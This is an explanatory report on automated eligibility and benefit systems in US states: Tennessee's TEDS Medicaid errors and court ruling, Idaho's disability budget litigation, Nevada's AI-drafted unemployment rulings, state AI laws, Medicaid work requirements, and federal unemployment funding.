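TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid program, covers about 1.7 million people. Since 2019 it has used the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS), which Deloitte built. Michigan later chose Deloitte to replace MiDAS. *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee in a class action by people who had lost coverage, describes how TEDS works.

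TEDS applies a series of rules and can decide a case "without human intervention," often approving people overnight. TennCare's policy is to renew coverage automatically if its records show that someone qualifies in any category. Everyone else gets a form, and people who don't return it lose their coverage.

The number of cases helps explain why the state wanted automation. Each month before the pandemic, TennCare handled about 100,000 annual renewals and 200,000 other eligibility checks. At ten minutes each, these would take 50,000 hours a month, or the full-time work of more than 300 people.

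In its first months, TEDS made serious mistakes about people who had once received Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal benefit for people with low incomes who are elderly, blind or disabled. Three groups can keep Medicaid after losing SSI, and TEDS did not consistently load the information that identified them:

- **Disabled adult children** became disabled before they were 22 and lost SSI because they began drawing Social Security on a parent's record. TennCare does not count that Social Security income.
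- **The Pickle group**, named after a federal amendment, also moved from SSI to Social Security. TennCare ignores only the cost-of-living increases they have received since then.
- **Some disabled widows and widowers** between 50 and 65 would still qualify for SSI if the agency ignored the Social Security they receive as survivors, or the increases in it.

Suppose the income limit is $1,000 a month and someone receives $1,500 from Social Security, including $200 from cost-of-living increases. If this person is classified as a disabled adult child, none of that income counts and they qualify. The Pickle group excludes only the $200, which leaves $1,300 in countable income, so they would not qualify that way.

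Michael Hill and Kerry Vaughn were both disabled adult children, but when TennCare moved their records into TEDS in January 2019, they ended up in the Pickle group. TEDS classified Hill's income as too high and began ending his coverage. Vaughn received a notice that hers would end too.

The move also merged DiJuana Davis's family with another family that had the same case number in the old system. TennCare sent its requests for information to the wrong address and got no reply, and in August 2019 TEDS ended coverage for Davis and her five children. She found out when she called three days later, and she could not have a surgery that TennCare had already approved. As in Michigan, the software acted on a missing reply from someone who had never received the request. TennCare had no way to identify others it had misplaced and relied on them to appeal or reapply.

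Employees didn't reliably catch these errors. Until 2020 they had to search another part of the system for information that TEDS had failed to load, and they didn't always do so. In 2023 an employee looked for Patrick Guyton's status in the usual place, didn't find it, and wrongly sent him a notice that his coverage would end.

After a five-day trial, the court ruled in August 2024 that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, the Due Process Clause and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The enrollees won ten of the fifteen issues at least in part. Because of programming errors and design defects, TEDS had not consistently considered every eligibility category. TennCare had also denied people hearings they were entitled to and refused to make exceptions for people who said they had never received a notice.

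TEDS assembles its notices from if-then rules, and every notice ending coverage said that TennCare had looked at the person "for different kinds of coverage." The notices said this even when a programming error had excluded a category from consideration, and the court found such statements misleading. It also faulted TennCare for citing a 95-page set of regulations as the legal basis for its decisions.

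The enrollees did not prove that TennCare had no way to accommodate people with disabilities. None of the fifteen issues concerned whether software may end someone's coverage, so under the ruling Tennessee may still use TEDS if it fixes the errors, notices and hearings. According to the Tennessee Justice Center, an advocacy group, the court then ordered both sides to mediate and planned a hearing on remedies if mediation failed. They were still at that stage in late 2025.

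### Idaho's disability budgets

Idaho used a formula to set budgets for Medicaid services that support adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities. People carried out the assessments and could review a reduction before confirming it, but the budget tool calculated the amount. In 2016 a federal court held in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights," according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. The ACLU of Idaho represents the participants in the case.

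The court also ordered the state to give people copies of their budget calculations and show how it arrived at its formulas, as the ACLU of Idaho's *Important Documents* explains. In Arkansas, Ethel Jacobs's family needed a trial to get similar information.

The two sides then settled, and the court approved the agreement in January 2017. Idaho promised to replace the budget tool with a new model, developed with participants and an outside expert, by June 2022. In the meantime, people could appeal when they received their budget or when they submitted their plan for using it, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Questions & Answers*.

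The state missed the date. Lawyers for the participants raised new concerns about the model in late spring 2022, according to a document in the Idaho Legislature's records (2026). In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps a judge supervise a case, to work with both sides on a new system. The following September the state was still choosing a new assessment, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

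Under the ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2016), the interim period lasts until the state stops using the old tool to calculate budgets. Idaho therefore seems to have still been using the tool about nine years after a court found it unconstitutional. Arkansas had its formula back within five months because the judge had objected only to how the state adopted it, while Idaho had the much harder task of designing a better method. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho kept the power to enforce the agreement, according to its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025).

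Idaho also asked the court for permission to keep recipients from seeing the assessment's manual, whose publisher restricts access. U.S. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale refused, ruling that withholding the manual even during appeals "defies logic," according to the ACLU of Idaho. The state could either release the manual or choose another assessment. Any state that buys its decision rules from a company could face the same choice.

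### Nevada's use of generative AI

Nevada has gone further by using generative AI to draft rulings on unemployment appeals. A claimant or employer who disputes a benefit decision gets a hearing before a referee, a state employee who decides the case. The AI reviews the hearing transcript and documents, checks the law and drafts a ruling, which the referee must approve before it takes effect.

Nevada had Google build the tool from an existing model. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, it retrieves material from a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals, which should make it less likely to invent rules. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in March 2026 that, in testing, the tool had sometimes cited the wrong law and missed some of the documents. Christopher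 Sewell, the agency's director, said the agency had fixed both problems.

The contract requires the tool to be right nine times out of ten, as judged by state employees, and the agency wants it to do somewhat better. At 90 percent accuracy, referees would have to catch 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000 appeals. That is hard because a well-written draft may not show which document it overlooked. Unlike Michigan's examiners, though, the referees have the advantage of having heard the witnesses in person.

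The tool's time savings are unclear. Officials said it could produce a ruling in 5 minutes, while a referee takes 10 minutes to several hours. An agency spokesperson said human review could add 10 to 30 minutes. The total of 15 to 35 minutes would be slower than the old process for the simplest cases and much faster for complicated ones. Officials told Route Fifty that the tool had made the process four times quicker, but the state had not yet begun to use it (*Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, 2025).

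Nevada wanted the tool because the pandemic had pushed weekly claims from about 20,000 to 200,000 and created a huge backlog of appeals. That backlog has since shrunk, which weakens the case for a $2.6 million system. Senator Skip Daly worried that staff would come to rely on it: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

Later in 2026, *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion article in The Nevada Independent, said that the state had introduced the tool and that claimants could not opt out. The published evidence about the tool's accuracy comes from the agency's own tests. An independent audit could measure how often the referees' final rulings differed from the drafts.

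### State laws on automated decisions

Michigan's ban on computer-only fraud findings covers only unemployment insurance. Some other states have passed broader laws about artificial intelligence in government. Montana's House Bill 178, passed in 2025, limits how state and local agencies use AI and requires a person in a responsible position to review certain decisions or recommendations. Connecticut's 2023 law requires agencies to list their AI systems and assess whether they could cause unlawful discrimination, but it does not require anyone to review individual decisions.

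If these laws apply only to software that learns from data or works out for itself how to produce an answer, they may not cover systems that follow fixed rules, such as MiDAS, Arkansas's formula and much of TEDS. Like Michigan's ban, laws that require human review also tend not to specify how long the review should take or what the reviewer must read.

Nevada mainly relies on a 2024 policy that sets minimum standards for state agencies and bars them from using AI to create discriminatory content or from using personal data they have not anonymized. Senator Dina Neal objected that the state was sending people's cases through the tool without their consent. Her 2025 bill for much stronger oversight failed, but she plans to try again in 2027. The federal government may resist such laws. President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and a task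 force to challenge state laws that conflict with it.

### Medicaid work requirements

The federal budget law of July 2025 will soon give states much more to check. It requires many adults on Medicaid to show 80 hours a month of work, study or community service, or monthly earnings of $580, the pay for 80 hours at the federal minimum wage. The rule mainly covers people who qualified through the Affordable Care Act's expansion of Medicaid, which Michigan, Indiana and Arkansas adopted. States must begin by January 2027 unless federal officials give them more time. They will also have to renew most of these adults' coverage every six months instead of every year.

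The law requires states to use information they already have where possible, such as payroll records, before asking people for proof. This is a good use of software because each automatic match spares someone a form. But the records may not show that a person is too ill to work or is caring for a young child, either of which can exempt them. If the state can't confirm that someone meets the requirement, it must send a notice and allow 30 days to respond, so the people who most need an exemption may have the most paperwork.

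Quarterly wage reports could also cause the problem they caused in Michigan. Someone who earned nothing in the first month of a quarter and $600 in each of the other two would have a reported total of $1,200. That averages $400 a month, below the $580 threshold, so a state that relied on the average would wrongly conclude that this person had fallen short in all three months.

Arkansas tried a Medicaid work requirement in 2018. More than 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal judge stopped the requirement in March 2019. At first, people had to report their hours through a website, so some of those who lost coverage may have been working or exempt.

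The 2025 law puts similar pressure on state food stamp programs. It extended work rules to more recipients and raised the states' share of administrative costs from 50 to 75 percent, starting in October 2026. A year later, states with high payment error rates must start paying part of the benefits themselves. States therefore have more cases to check, less federal money for staff, and a new reason to avoid approving anyone by mistake. NASWA, the association of state workforce agencies, asks Congress in its *2026 Legislative Priorities* for more permanent funding for employment services, partly because of the new requirements.

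### Federal money for unemployment systems

The Century Foundation's *Can AI Improve America's Unemployment Safety Net* reports that states are turning to AI to process unemployment claims and flag fraud as federal funding shrinks. A panel the foundation convened urged them to do so carefully.

In June 2026 the Labor Department wrote to governors about unemployment fraud. *DOL Warns States to Address Unemployment Fraud* (2026), a summary by the Connecticut business group CBIA, reports that the department told states to improve identity checks and modernize their technology or risk losing some administrative funding.

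The Department had already withdrawn money meant for some of this work. In 2021 Congress funded grants to help states detect fraud, make benefits easier to get and pay them on time, and the Department awarded more than $780 million. In May 2025 it told states to return what they had not spent. The National Employment Law Project objected in its *Letter on Rescinding Funds for Improving Unemployment Insurance Systems* (2025) that Congress had made the money available "until expended."

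Michigan and 13 other states sued in October 2026 over canceled unemployment funding (Hedin, 2026, *Michigan, 13 other states suing Trump administration over termination of unemployment funding*). They filed in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the federal government, to challenge the cancellation of more than $45 million, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Dan Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration's Funding Cuts to Unemployment System* (2026).

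That is an average of about $3.2 million per state, or about 4 percent of the $78 million that Michigan agreed to pay Deloitte for its new system. The money could pay for smaller improvements, but not for replacing an old computer system. The Department has since offered states some money for identity checks through Login.gov, the federal sign-in service. Those checks can help stop impostors, but they can't show whether a genuine claimant meant to deceive.
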